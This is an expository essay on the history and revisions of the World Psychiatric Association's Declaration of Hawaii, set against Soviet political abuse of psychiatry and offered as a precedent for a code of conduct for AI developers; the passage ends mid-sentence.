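# The Declaration of Hawaii as a model for a code of conduct for AI developers

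## What is a professional code of ethics, and what is the Declaration of Hawaii?

The Declaration of Hawaii was the first international code of ethics for psychiatrists. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national psychiatric societies, adopted it unanimously in Honolulu in 1977, after years of reports that Soviet psychiatrists were confining political dissidents. *The Declaration of Hawaii* (World Psychiatric Association, 1977) has a preamble and ten numbered guidelines, and takes up less than two pages in print. Its stated purpose was to "guide individual psychiatrists and help form their consciences", and none of the guidelines carries a penalty.

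Anyone who wants a code for AI practitioners, meaning the individuals who design, train, test or release artificial intelligence systems, can look to psychiatry for a precedent that is almost fifty years old. Which parts of it they could copy depends largely on arrangements that are rarely written into a code, such as who admits people to the occupation and who can expel them.

### What makes an occupation a profession

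Medicine is the usual model of a profession. A doctor has specialised knowledge that takes years to acquire. Patients lack that knowledge, so they cannot judge the service well, often not even afterwards, since some recover despite bad treatment and some die despite good treatment. Somebody else therefore has to check doctors' competence and conduct. The profession controls entry through training and examinations, the state grants a licence (legal permission to practise) that can be withdrawn, and some body disciplines members who abuse their position. Scholars disagree about exactly which occupations count as professions, and many occupations, such as journalism and management consulting, have expertise and public influence without any licence.

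Few clients are in a worse position than psychiatric patients to judge the service they receive. Within legal limits, a psychiatrist can treat a person who refuses treatment, and the patient's protest may itself look like a symptom.

AI practitioners also have specialised knowledge, and most people who use their products or live with the consequences cannot inspect the work. However, engineers do not need a personal licence from the state to train a model, nor do they have to take a compulsory examination. If one company dismisses an engineer for misconduct, no professional body can stop another company from hiring them.

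### Why professions write codes

Professions often write codes when people have stopped trusting them. *Codes of ethics for psychiatrists* (Bloch, Kenn and Lim, 2022) traces the origins of several. The American Psychiatric Association began work in 1970 on the first code specifically for psychiatrists and published it in 1973. Malpractice claims were rising sharply at the time, and the psychiatrist Robert Moore recorded growing complaints that psychiatry "will not or cannot police itself". The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists published its code in 1992, after a series of sexual boundary violations and after unethical conduct at two psychiatric services had damaged the profession's reputation. Russian psychiatrists wrote theirs in the early 1990s, once the Soviet state no longer controlled them, partly to show that they were free of political interference. Irish psychiatrists,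 by contrast, wrote theirs promptly after the country's Medical Council asked medical organisations to produce codes.

Professions also adopt codes to avoid outside regulation, though they advertise this motive less. Bloch and colleagues openly argue that an association with a code could govern itself and escape the whims of a "faceless bureaucracy" such as a licensing authority. Through a code, a profession promises the public good conduct and asks to regulate itself. Wanting both is not dishonest, but the public has reason to grant self-regulation only if somebody makes sure that members keep the promise, and codes differ enormously in how they provide for this.

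### Codes of ethics and codes of conduct

A code of ethics is a profession's written statement of the principles its members should follow. A code of conduct is a set of specific rules, usually precise enough that people can recognise and punish a breach. In a school, for example, "Teachers should treat every pupil fairly" belongs in a code of ethics, while "Teachers must not accept a gift worth more than £50 from a parent" belongs in a code of conduct. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a teacher broke the first rule, but they could settle a question about the second by checking the price of the gift.

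Real codes mix general principles with specific rules. The American Psychiatric Association's code combines a general duty to respect human dignity with rules on charging for missed appointments, and the Argentinian code includes a plain ban on falsifying professional records. The Declaration of Hawaii is mostly principle, beginning with the duty to serve the patient's best interest, but it also has provisions that an outsider could check. For example, a psychiatrist who has to break a patient's confidence must tell the patient immediately.

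The WPA has a Code of Ethics for psychiatrists in general and a separate Code of Conduct for its own officers. Under the complaints procedure in its *Manual of Procedures* (2024), an officer who breaches the Code of Conduct commits misconduct in office and can lose the post. The WPA therefore has more control over the conduct of its officers than over that of psychiatrists in general.

Vague wording is sometimes deliberate. When the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, a society of forensic psychiatrists, wrote its code, it preferred the word "guideline" to "principle" because, according to Bloch and colleagues, it feared that members could be sued for failing to meet explicit standards. People drafting a code for an industry with a lot of money at stake will probably encounter the same worry.

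### Self-regulation and statutory regulation

In self-regulation, the people or firms bound by the rules make and enforce them, and no public authority decides cases. A statutory regulator is a body created by law that can decide cases and impose penalties or remove the right to practise. When a builders' association expels a member for shoddy work, which is self-regulation, the builder can no longer use its logo but can keep building. When a food-safety authority, which is a statutory regulator, shuts a dirty restaurant, the owner breaks the law by reopening in defiance of the order.

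A British psychiatrist may be subject to both the Royal College of Psychiatrists and the General Medical Council. The College is a membership body with a code of ethics, and a doctor who leaves it can still practise. The Council is a statutory regulator that keeps the register of doctors, and a doctor whom a tribunal strikes off the register cannot practise.

Psychiatric societies have tried both investigating complaints themselves and leaving this to an outside body. In the American Psychiatric Association, a local ethics committee looks into each complaint, and penalties for violations range from admonition to expulsion. A national committee investigates serious cases more extensively. Paul Appelbaum, a former president of the association, told Bloch and colleagues that such inquiries are cumbersome and costly, and that a panel made up only of psychiatrists is prone to bias and lacks expertise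 in fair procedure. The Australasian college set up a similar system, soon had the same problems, and passed the task to a statutory body. The college now reviews that body's final judgement and decides whether to take action of its own.

Bloch and colleagues could identify only 15 codes among the 143 member societies of the WPA. Only three associations (the American, the Argentinian and the Colombian) appeared to have used a code to investigate a member's conduct. The researchers worked mainly from websites, which some societies don't have, so they may have missed a few codes, but they would have to have missed a great many for most societies to have one.

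### How the WPA works, and why it cannot strike off a doctor

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) began in 1950 as a body for organising world congresses, and its members formally founded it as an association in 1961. According to *About WPA*, it represents 147 societies in 123 countries and more than 250,000 psychiatrists, who belong through their national societies. The WPA's *Statutes and By-Laws* (2023) normally require a member society to be national in scope, to deal with the whole field of psychiatry and to have been active for three years. Psychiatrists can join directly only if their country has no member society, and they then have no vote.

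The highest authority is the General Assembly, in which representatives of the member societies ordinarily meet every three years. It can suspend or exclude a society by a two-thirds vote. In exceptional circumstances, such as when a society refuses to cooperate with an ethics investigation, the Executive Committee can suspend the society until the Assembly next meets. An excluded society loses its vote and its international standing, but it and its members can continue their work.

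A complaint about an individual psychiatrist goes first to the Secretary General of the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), who decides whether to refer it to the Committee on Ethics and Review. A small subcommittee then examines it. If the case deserves further investigation, a task force takes over and has 12 weeks to reach a conclusion, unless it obtains more time. The task force normally includes the president of the national society concerned, or a delegate, unless that president made the complaint or is its target. The proceedings are confidential. If the committee finds a serious violation, the WPA can issue a reprimand and ask for corrective action, or arrange a programme of education. It can also recommend that the member society suspend or expel the psychiatrist, but any expulsion is up to the society.

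Even after an expulsion, the psychiatrist could usually go on seeing patients, because the right to practise medicine comes from each country's law. The WPA is a private, non-profit association under Swiss law, based in Geneva, and no state has given it power over medical licences. A national licensing authority could take up the same case, but it would apply its own rules and would not have to follow the WPA's findings.

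The WPA's current Code of Ethics reflects this division of power. The WPA asks its member societies to endorse five principles and confirm that their own codes do not conflict with them, and it leaves it to the national codes to bind individual psychiatrists. The member societies helped shape this arrangement. According to the *WPA Code of Ethics for Psychiatry*, delegates who discussed a draft in Berlin in 2017 were mainly concerned with how it would apply to societies that already had a code. After further comments in 2019, the WPA revised the text to clarify this.

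The WPA relies on national codes to bind individual psychiatrists, but researchers could find a code for only about one in ten societies, which leaves a gap in most countries. Some societies fill it with the code of their country's whole medical profession, as Israel's does, and many rely on the WPA's own declarations. In 2023 the WPA adopted a companion code under which societies should set up ethics committees, write national codes and develop procedures for investigating complaints. The WPA can urge societies to do this, but its ultimate sanction is still a vote of the other societies.

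These are the rules of 2023. The World Psychiatric Association announced in *WCP 2026* (2026), a notice about its Stockholm congress, that revised statutes would go before the General Assembly on 26 September 2026.

### The texts in order

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) amended the Declaration of Hawaii once and then adopted a successor, the *WPA Madrid Declaration on Ethical Standards for Psychiatric Practice* (1996). Its heading lists four later assemblies that added to it. The WPA's full Code of Ethics followed in 2020, after about nine years of work.

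| Date | Place | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Honolulu | Declaration of Hawaii |
| 1983 | Vienna | Amendment of the Declaration of Hawaii |
| 25 August 1996 | Madrid | Declaration of Madrid |
| 8 August 1999 | Hamburg | Additions to the Declaration of Madrid |
| 26 August 2002 | Yokohama | Further additions |
| 12 September 2005 | Cairo | Further additions |
| 21 September 2011 | Buenos Aires | Further additions |
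| October 2020 | Online assembly | Code of Ethics for Psychiatry |

Sources disagree about when the Declaration of Madrid last changed. Lewis and Callard, who compared the WPA's statements with other documents on patients' rights, give September 2011, but the introduction to the Code of Ethics gives 2014. The General Assembly approved the Code again on 30 September 2023. The WPA still describes its earlier declarations, including Hawaii, as "important adjuncts" to the Code, so they have not lapsed.

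## Why did psychiatrists write the code in 1977, and what did it demand?

The Declaration of Hawaii originated with 150 pages of documents that the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled to the West in 1971. They included the reports that Soviet psychiatrists had used to commit six critics of the government to mental hospitals. The police had arrested Bukovsky himself in 1963 for having copies of *The New Class*, a Yugoslav critique of communist rule. Psychiatrists declared him insane, and he spent a year and a half in a prison hospital in Leningrad.

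The documents came with a letter to psychiatrists abroad, which the journalist I. F. Stone quoted in The New York Review of Books in February 1972. In the letter, Bukovsky accepted that nobody could diagnose a person from a distance, so he asked only whether the reports contained enough evidence to justify isolating these six people from society.

Forty-four British psychiatrists studied the reports and published their answer in *The Times* that September. In four of the six people, they found no symptoms that called for treatment. The other two had been ill seven and eighteen years before their arrests, but the reports recorded no relapse. The group concluded that all six seemed to have been diagnosed purely for exercising basic freedoms. It urged colleagues to raise the matter at the WPA's congress in Mexico City. *No 22* (1971) of the Chronicle of Current Events, an underground Soviet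 periodical, carried the appeal to Soviet readers. By then the police had arrested Bukovsky again. A court later sentenced him to seven years in camps and prison and five in exile.

Nobody knows exactly how many people Soviet psychiatrists confined for their opinions. The psychiatrist Sidney Bloch and the political scientist Peter Reddaway, whose book *Russia's Political Hospitals* came out in 1977, knew of about 210 dissidents interned since 1962 and assumed there were others. Robert van Voren, a Dutch campaigner who has worked on the issue since the 1970s, puts the total in the thousands.

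### Sluggish schizophrenia

Psychiatrists mainly used the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia" against dissidents, according to van Voren's *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021). Andrei Snezhnevsky, the most powerful psychiatrist in the Soviet Union, developed the concept. People with schizophrenia typically have psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations or delusions. Snezhnevsky's theory was that the sluggish form progresses weakly without these symptoms, and that doctors can infer it from indirect signs and minor changes in personality. Western psychiatrists at the time were instead narrowing the diagnosis of schizophrenia to the most severe cases, as Kosenko and Steger (2023) explain in *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, a study based on West German archives.

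Some of Snezhnevsky's colleagues broadened the concept further. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater, who reviewed Bloch and Reddaway's book in *Book Reviews* (1978), reports that the forensic psychiatrist Professor Lunts thought the disease could be present "theoretically" without clear symptoms or any change that other people would notice. Hardly any observation could then count against the diagnosis. If an engineer wrote angry letters about corruption but was otherwise a good colleague and a calm father, a psychiatrist could call the letters a symptom and say the disease wasn't showing the rest of the time. Bloch and Reddaway found that psychiatrists' reports to the courts often left out a dissident's solid work record and good social adjustment.

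The diagnosis also had legal consequences. Georgi Morozov directed the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, the leading centre for the psychiatric examination of dissidents. He stated that people with schizophrenia were, with rare exceptions, not responsible for their actions, and a court could order compulsory treatment for a defendant who was not responsible. The mathematician Alexander Yesenin-Volpin, whom the authorities had put in mental institutions five times, described the procedure to American senators in *Abuse of Psychiatry for Political Repression in the Soviet Union* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1972). The court could decide in the defendant's absence, and the defence lawyer did not have to meet the client. The court also did not consider whether the defendant had sincerely believed the "slander", because it treated a mad person's intentions as irrelevant.

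Van Voren (2016) points out in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* that a hospital had two advantages over a prison for the authorities. A hospital stay has no fixed end, and a government that calls its critics mad does not have to answer them. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said of people who might call for opposition to communism that "clearly the mental state of such people is not normal".

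John Wing, a London professor who specialised in schizophrenia, wrote in the *British Medical Journal* in 1974 that he would have described many of the Soviet cases as personality disorders. He thought the Soviet concept of schizophrenia was dangerous because it was combined with laws that treated political opinions as crimes. A broad diagnosis is not an abuse in itself. A British doctor who overdiagnosed schizophrenia would have harmed patients, but would not have been sent a steady supply of arrested dissidents to diagnose. Morozov replied that the Soviet concept was much the same as the Western one. Kosenko and Steger, like most later writers, find that the difference was large.

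### From Mexico City to Honolulu

About 7,000 psychiatrists attended the Mexico City congress, which opened on 28 November 1971. Its president, Ramón de la Fuente, said in his opening address that silence about such abuses would weigh heavily on psychiatrists' consciences. When speakers demanded a condemnation, Snezhnevsky and the rest of the Soviet delegation walked out, complaining that there was no official interpretation into Russian. Two American psychiatrists had brought resolutions of protest, but only official delegates could enter the General Assembly, and the two could not persuade the American delegation to introduce the resolutions. The WPA's leaders said they had no procedure for taking a position. A proposal for an ethics committee also failed.

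Kosenko and Steger offer a more sympathetic explanation. The Executive Committee had heard only the accusers and thought it owed the Soviet society a hearing before making any statement. That was a fair reason for caution before the congress, but a weaker one afterwards, because the Soviet delegates had the chance to reply in Mexico City and left the room.

Some delegates privately begged their Soviet colleagues to support a resolution against detaining people solely for political dissent "no matter where it occurs". Boris Lebedev, a psychiatrist from Leningrad, told an American reporter that Soviet psychiatrists agreed with the principle but would not support any resolution that the Western press could use to attack their country. They might therefore accept a rule that accused nobody. The American Psychiatric Association adopted the resolution on its own that December, and the WPA circulated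 it in May 1972. The West German association issued a similar statement, but no other member society responded to either text.

Under American pressure, the WPA's Executive Committee agreed to a compromise and set up a working party on ethics on 8 October 1973, at a meeting in Yerevan in Soviet Armenia. Some accounts date the group to 1971, the year of the failed proposal. The members were Gerdt Wretmark and Clarence Blomquist from Sweden and Leo Eitinger from Norway. The WPA chose "neutral" Scandinavians whom both Western and Eastern societies could accept. Their job was to identify ethical problems in psychiatry, gather information and suggest what an ethics committee should do.

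The Executive Committee was in Yerevan for a symposium on schizophrenia, and the Soviet society invited participants to come to the Serbsky Institute and discuss the allegations. One group accepted but said beforehand that nobody could settle such a complex matter in a day. Thirteen Western participants went to the institute on 15 October. They looked at the records of six well-known dissidents whom Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed as mentally ill, and took part in examining one patient as a "typical case". They reached no firm conclusion, but Soviet propaganda claimed that Western psychiatrists had confirmed the diagnoses.

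In 1976, the Soviet health ministry considered using similar visits again. Secret papers translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017) include a plan to show foreign specialists individual hospitals and the case histories of the dissidents the Western press mentioned most often. The ministry also promised to inspect the hospitals and eliminate "shortcomings". An ethics body that relies on such visits sees only what its hosts have prepared.

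Meanwhile, participants at a WPA seminar in Strasbourg in October 1974 discussed human rights and concluded that regional meetings would work better than a single worldwide ethics committee. Snezhnevsky and his colleague Eduard Babayan attended, so the men under suspicion were helping to decide how the profession would deal with ethics. In November 1975, participants at another seminar, in Mérida, Venezuela, reviewed the existing medical codes, from the Hippocratic Oath to the new Declaration of Tokyo on torture. They proposed that the next congress, in Honolulu, adopt a declaration of general principles.

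The WPA asked Blomquist to draft the Declaration. He was a practising psychiatrist with a doctorate in philosophy, and he taught medical ethics at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm when hardly anyone else did. Halldin's *… vissheten av att ha fått leva ett liv långt rikare* (2011), a portrait by a doctor who had worked under him, records that Blomquist wrote the rules in 1975 and 1976 at the Hastings Center, an institute for medical ethics in New York. The WPA adopted the ninth version. Blomquist also saw abuse outside the Soviet Union, and stressed that American cities left people with chronic psychosis without any care. This may be why the Declaration begins with the fair distribution of health resources as well as the interests of the patient.

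According to Bloch and colleagues, Blomquist considered the older medical codes unsuitable because they were paternalistic and paid too little attention to the public interest. In his commentary, published with the Declaration in 1978, he wrote that European medicine, influenced by the Hippocratic Oath, trusted the doctor to know what was good for the patient, while American medicine, in the spirit of the Constitution, gave more weight to the patient's rights. He wanted a code that would respect patients' decisions and still let a psychiatrist protect somebody too ill to decide. The code was also meant to inform a psychiatrist's conscience, not replace it. Its preamble puts conscience and personal judgement first, with written rules to clarify what they require.

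The Declaration does not contain the word "political" or "dissident". In September 1976, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the party leadership that several participants at a WPA symposium in London that June had tried to insert a clause about "political dissidents". It reported that Marat Vartanyan, the Soviet member of the Executive Committee, had opposed the clause and that the proposal had failed. The KGB had an interest in reporting successes, but the final text is consistent with its account. The General Assembly passed the Declaration unanimously while the Soviet society was still a member, and condemned the Soviet abuses by name in a separate resolution.

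### Was the ethics committee a diversion?

Bloch and Reddaway suspected that the WPA's leaders used ethics to avoid dealing with the dissidents. Denis Leigh, the WPA's British Secretary General, had proposed an ethics committee. They considered it a diversionary tactic because it would set general principles without addressing specific cases. Bloch was still angry at the Honolulu congress, where he told a press conference that the WPA had "swept under the carpet" the whole matter in 1971, according to a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

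The timing supports them. In September 1973 Gerd Huber, a West German psychiatrist who was due to speak at the Yerevan symposium, asked Leigh to encourage the Western participants to call for an international commission to examine the dissidents. Leigh refused, saying that no national society had complained about the Soviet one. That was at best narrowly true. According to Stone's article, the board of the Canadian Psychiatric Association had already endorsed findings of Soviet abuse and asked the WPA for further study. Less than two weeks after Leigh's refusal, the Executive Committee set up the working party, whose remit did not mention any named patient.

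Kosenko and Steger reject the charge of diversion. They argue that the seminars were important and led to a code that improved ethical standards in psychiatry. They also argue that it was hard to form an ethics committee when medical ethics was not yet an established discipline. They found that the WPA's internal papers did not rule out expelling the Soviet society. In November 1974, the Executive Committee decided over Vartanyan's objection to send the *British Medical Journal* a denial of a statement by Morozov, which suggests that the WPA was not only trying to protect its Soviet members.

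In a 1975 article on the affair, however, Leigh stressed that the visitors to the Serbsky Institute had gone in a personal capacity, and said the European Commission of Human Rights was the body with jurisdiction. The Soviet Union did not belong to the Council of Europe, so the Commission could not have heard a case against it.

Neither side has good evidence of what Leigh intended. Shyrokova (2014), in *Debates within the Western Scientific Community on Repressive Psychiatric Practices*, notes that Bloch and Reddaway had to rely mainly on underground publications and the testimony of émigrés. These sources are valuable on the hospitals but much less so on the WPA's private discussions. Kosenko and Steger had minutes and letters, but their finding that the ethics work was worthwhile doesn't settle why the WPA began it. Officials can set up a useful committee to postpone an awkward decision.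 Most plausibly, Leigh wanted to keep the Soviet society in the WPA and thought general principles were the most it would accept. Bloch has since become milder, and in 2022 he and his colleagues wrote only that the WPA was "initially sceptical" of the evidence.

### The ten guidelines

The first four guidelines mostly concern ordinary treatment. Under guideline 1, psychiatrists serve the patient's best interest but must also care about the common good. Guideline 2 entitles every patient to the best therapy available. Psychiatrists are responsible for treatment their staff give, and should consult a more experienced colleague if the patient reasonably asks. Guideline 3 bases therapy on mutual agreement. Psychiatrists who see somebody for another purpose, such as a report to a court, must thoroughly explain what the relationship is. A doctor at the Serbsky Institute would therefore have had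 to tell a dissident at the outset that the interview was not therapy. Under guideline 4, psychiatrists should tell patients about their illness and the alternatives for treatment, and patients should be able to choose among those alternatives.

Guidelines 5 to 7 bear most directly on the Soviet abuses. Guideline 5 bans treatment against a patient's will unless the patient cannot express their wishes or, because of psychiatric illness, cannot see their own best interest or is a severe threat to others. Even then, the treatment must be in the patient's best interests, and the psychiatrist must be able to presume that the patient would later agree to it. Whenever possible, someone close to the patient must also consent.

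Under guideline 6, patients must be released as soon as these conditions no longer apply, unless they choose to stay. An "independent and neutral body of appeal" must regularly review every case of compulsory treatment or detention. Hospitals must tell patients about this body and let them appeal to it without interference, personally or through a representative.

Guideline 7 forbids psychiatrists to use their profession to maltreat individuals or groups, or to take part in compulsory psychiatric treatment "in the absence of psychiatric illness". If a patient or a third party demands something contrary to scientific or ethical principles, the psychiatrist "must refuse to cooperate". The third party could be a relative who wants a family member out of the house, or a state agency such as the KGB.

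Guideline 8 protects confidentiality. Guideline 9 requires informed consent before psychiatrists present a patient to a class or enroll one in a study. The study's risks must also be reasonable in relation to its benefits.

Guideline 10 begins with the right to withdraw from voluntary treatment, teaching or research at any time, with no effect on the psychiatrist's efforts to help. It ends with a duty to stop all programmes "that may evolve contrary to the principles of this Declaration". Suppose a psychiatrist starts a drug trial with proper consent, and six months later discovers that nurses are pressing patients to stay in it. The original consent forms don't justify continuing the trial, and she has to end it if she can't correct the problem.

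This duty is unusual because it applies to work that was acceptable when it began. It is also vague. "May evolve" could refer to a programme that has already gone wrong or to one that might. The text doesn't specify who decides, or distinguish between a head of department, who can close a programme, and a junior doctor, who can usually only leave it.

### General Grigorenko's case

Pyotr Grigorenko was a Soviet general and a hero of the Second World War. Psychiatrists first committed him to hospital in 1964, after he had vigorously criticised human-rights abuses (*Psychiatric Abuses Once Led to Cold War Confrontation*, Psychiatric News). A report on him was among the six that Bukovsky smuggled out. Although this first committal came thirteen years before the Declaration, his case is a good test of what the Declaration could have achieved.

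His doctors regarded his "reformist ideas" as pathological. If they were right, guideline 5 did little to stop them from treating him against his will. A man whose illness is wanting to reform the state will not see that he needs treatment, and his refusal looks like further proof that he is ill. His doctors could also have argued that treatment was in his best interests, since the alternative might be a labour camp. Yesenin-Volpin himself gave this argument some support when he told the senators that psychiatric confinement had at times saved people from greater calamities. But the argument fails for the special hospitals, which held the criminally insane under guard, and where, as Bloch and Reddaway documented, the orderlies were violent criminals who beat patients.

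Retroactive consent could not reliably protect sane dissidents, because Soviet hospitals could pressure them into agreeing that the doctors had been right to lock them up. The geophysicist Nikolai Samsonov, whose obituary Stone reprinted, entered a prison hospital in 1956 after writing to the party leadership about Stalin's crimes. Several doctors there considered him healthy but advised him to state in writing that he had been of unsound mind when he wrote the letter, since this would prove his "recovery". He refused for eight years, during which the hospital forcibly injected him despite his diseased liver. In 1964, afraid of dying there, he signed a statement that would have looked like sincere consent to anyone who read only his file, and the hospital discharged him.

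Walter von Baeyer, a West German professor and former vice-president of the WPA, reached the opposite conclusion about Grigorenko. In the *British Medical Journal* in 1974, he argued that the general's views were not "absurd, bizarre, or egocentric", as a paranoid schizophrenic's delusions would be. If Grigorenko had no illness, guideline 5 gave no grounds for treating him by force, and guideline 7 forbade it. The code's wording fits either diagnosis, so whether it allowed forced treatment depended on who made the diagnosis. A code for AI companies would have the same weakness if it banned the release of dangerous models but let each company decide whether its own model was dangerous.

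Guideline 6 of the Declaration addresses this problem by requiring an independent appeal body. Soviet law already provided for something similar. According to Yesenin-Volpin's testimony, a medical commission was supposed to re-examine each patient at least every six months, and a court could then end the treatment. In practice, the commission usually wanted patients to admit that their confinement had been correct and their views wrong, and to promise to conform. Those who refused could stay in hospital for life. Regular review therefore could not help Grigorenko unless the reviewers were independent.

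Even a panel independent of the hospital and the KGB might not have been enough. According to van Voren, the authorities had permitted only one school of psychiatry since 1950, and Snezhnevsky led it. Honest reviewers from another city would have learned the same theory and might have made the same diagnosis. But some Soviet psychiatrists clearly did not diagnose every dissenter as ill. Samsonov's doctors thought him sane, and Stone inferred from dissidents' complaints that the secret police turned to the Serbsky Institute when psychiatrists elsewhere declined to certify a dissenter. An independent panel would probably have freed some people whose doctors were lying. It would have been less help to those whose doctors were sincerely mistaken, unless it could call in psychiatrists from outside Snezhnevsky's school.

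The Declaration does not even give the appeal body the power to order a release. An individual psychiatrist cannot set up an appeal body, because that takes a law. In 1967, American visitors asked Soviet officials why patients whom doctors had committed without a criminal case could not appeal to a court. The officials replied that psychiatrists had no motive to detain anyone unjustifiably.

That leaves the duty to refuse in guideline 7, which can only influence psychiatrists who realise they are doing something wrong. Van Voren thinks the leaders of Soviet psychiatry were cynical, but that most ordinary psychiatrists sincerely believed opponents of the regime were ill. An American delegation later found some support for this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost in Psychiatry*. Half of the alleged dissidents it re-examined had no mental illness by Western criteria, and doctors had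 admitted a significant number of these healthy patients in 1987 or 1988, when the government was liberalising and the Soviet press was attacking psychiatric abuses. Bloch and Reddaway saw more cynicism, pointing out that some psychiatrists would certify a recovery after a purely formal recantation, which makes little sense if the delusions were real.

Psychiatrists who did realise it had a great deal to lose. In 1971 Semyon Gluzman, a young Ukrainian psychiatrist, wrote a report concluding that Grigorenko's confinement was political and had no medical justification. The following year a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and three in internal exile, according to *Semyon Gluzman and the Unraveling of Soviet Psychiatry*, a University of Virginia law school page. The New York Review of Books gave a different reason for his arrest, that he had refused to work in a special hospital.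 Guideline 7 later required psychiatrists to refuse to treat healthy people in such places. Slater thought one could hardly expect prison doctors to be as heroic as the dissidents.

Blomquist wanted doctors to do more than refuse to take part in abuse. In a 1976 book, he called it an essential duty to raise the alarm about torture and the abuse of psychiatry. But the Declaration he drafted does not require psychiatrists to report a colleague, or require the WPA or its member societies to defend someone like Gluzman.

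## What drove the later revisions, and did lobotomy and electroconvulsive therapy play a part?

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) added Blomquist's duty to raise the alarm about abuse to its rules in 2020, when it adopted a Code of Ethics that requires psychiatrists to report abuse promptly to the appropriate authorities. The WPA's 2023 code for member societies also expects them to give "legal and moral protection" to members under government pressure to act unethically. Under such a rule, Semyon Gluzman's society would have owed him a defence in 1972, although some of its leaders were the psychiatrists whose work he had challenged.

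Some revisions strengthened the code, but between 1977 and 2020 the WPA also dropped safeguards that would have mattered to Soviet dissidents, including the independent appeal body.

### The 1983 amendment

The World Psychiatric Association amended the Declaration in Vienna on 10 July 1983. *Declaration of Hawaii / II* (1983) keeps the ten guidelines in the same order but rewrites nearly all of them. The stated aim of psychiatry changed from promoting health and "personal autonomy and growth", in the 1977 version, to treating mental illness and promoting mental health. The second guideline no longer refers to patients' autonomy over their own lives, and the word "autonomy" does not appear anywhere in the revised text.

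The 1983 revision narrowed the grounds for forced treatment. Under the 1977 text, a patient who understood what a drug would do for him and refused it could still be treated if his illness made him a serious threat to others. The 1983 text also required that he be unable to judge his own best interest, and that serious impairment to him or others be likely without treatment. However, psychiatrists no longer had to presume that the patient would later agree, or to seek the consent of someone close to him. Dropping the presumed agreement did little harm, since Soviet hospitals had shown how easily they could extract agreement from patients.

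The change to guideline 6 did more damage. It removed the requirement for regular independent review and only required psychiatrists to tell patients or their relatives about unspecified "mechanisms of appeal", so a Soviet doctor could have complied by mentioning the existing medical commission.

The revision made Guideline 7 broader in one way and narrower in another. The original banned compulsory treatment of people who were not ill. The new version bans any use of a psychiatrist's professional tools on them, which would include court reports as well as injections. But the ban applies only "once the absence of psychiatric illness has been established", which a follower of Snezhnevsky would never have done.

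The original Declaration let psychiatrists disclose a patient's secrets for the sake of "vital common values", a phrase that any government could have used. The 1983 text allows disclosure only to prevent serious harm. It keeps, word for word, the duty to stop programmes that go against the Declaration.

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) has given only a general reason for the amendment. On its history page, it attributes all three texts (1977, 1983 and 1996) to years of complaints about political abuse. Those complaints explain why the WPA kept returning to ethics, but not why it would delete an independent appeal body.

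Many of the edits seem to correct requirements that individual psychiatrists had no power to meet. These included the appeal body and the best therapy available, which a psychiatrist in a poor country cannot promise every patient. In 1983 the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) changed the latter to the best therapy "to his knowledge". Its new preamble noted the great differences in law, culture and wealth between countries and described the guidelines as "minimal requirements". The edits were therefore probably made to fix a drafting fault, though the WPA did so partly by requiring less of psychiatrists.

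### The Declaration of Madrid

The World Psychiatric Association's *Madrid Declaration on Ethical Standards for Psychiatric Practice* (1996) attributes the next revision to changing social attitudes and new medical developments. Bloch and colleagues likewise attribute it to dilemmas that had emerged since Hawaii, and mention euthanasia, torture and the death penalty. Torture was not new in 1996, but neither version of the Declaration of Hawaii had named it.

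Madrid has seven general guidelines, covering the aims of psychiatry, keeping up with science, partnership with patients, patients who cannot decide for themselves, assessments, confidentiality and research. Patients became partners "by right" in their treatment. Psychiatrists may treat people against their will only if withholding treatment would endanger the patient's life or somebody else's, a stricter test than either version of Hawaii had. Before assessing anyone, psychiatrists must explain the purpose, how others will use the findings and what the consequences could be.

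The WPA then added rules for specific situations. The first five date from 1996:

- On euthanasia, psychiatrists should remember that depression can distort a patient's wishes, and should treat the illness.
- They must not take part in torture, even if the authorities try to force them.
- They must not take part in executions or assess whether a prisoner is competent to be executed.
- They must not take part in decisions to end a pregnancy because of the sex of the fetus.
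- In organ donation, they should help patients make informed decisions and must not decide for them.

Some of these rules are precise enough for a code of conduct. For example, anyone can tell whether a psychiatrist assessed a prisoner for execution. In 1999, the WPA added rules on the media, ethnic discrimination and genetics. In 2002, it added rules on psychotherapy, the drug industry, conflicts with insurers and other third parties, and sexual contact with patients. The 2005 additions covered telling patients that they have dementia, the rights of psychiatrists, and dual responsibilities, such as those of a doctor who treats soldiers and also answers to the army. The WPA added a sixteenth rule in 2011.

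As this list grew, the revisions dropped parts of the 1977 code's core. Madrid's general guidelines have no ban on treating healthy people, no appeal body and no duty to stop a programme that has gone wrong. The closest replacement is the 2005 rule on psychiatrists' rights, which acknowledges that totalitarian regimes and "profit driven economical systems" can press psychiatrists to write inaccurate reports, but treats this mainly as a threat to psychiatrists' independence.

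The WPA adopted the Declaration of Madrid with little argument. In *The Declaration of Madrid and Current Psychiatric Practice* (1999), Norman Sartorius, then the WPA's president, recalls that the ethics committee had sent all member societies drafts several times, and that the General Assembly passed the text by acclamation. Delegates made some significant additions, including a duty to oppose insurers and governments that cover mental illness less generously than physical illness. They also agreed that societies that refused to ratify the Declaration could not remain members.

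Patients' and families' organisations could comment publicly only after the vote. A European federation of families called the text "unsatisfactory" from a carer's point of view, because only one of the seven guidelines mentioned families, and that one largely repeated what most European laws already required. The World Schizophrenia Fellowship complained that psychiatrists would consult families only once a patient was incapacitated. Some twenty years later, the 2020 Code gave the critics much of what they wanted by asking psychiatrists to support and collaborate with carers throughout treatment.

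### The Code of 2020

By then the Declaration of Madrid had become hard to use. Paul Appelbaum told Bloch and colleagues that some psychiatrists with expertise in ethics regarded it as a nebulous "aggregate of statements", especially when the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) had to judge whether a member society had behaved unethically. A group of senior WPA psychiatrists disagreed and wanted to keep a document they thought had proved its worth. The main reason for the new Code was therefore a fault in the Declaration's structure, though the WPA also presents the Code as a response to demands for transparency and accountability.

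The drafters replaced the list of situations with principles and numbered annotations, a format that several national codes already used. The Code has four sections, on clinical practice, education, research and public mental health. The clinical section rests on five principles:

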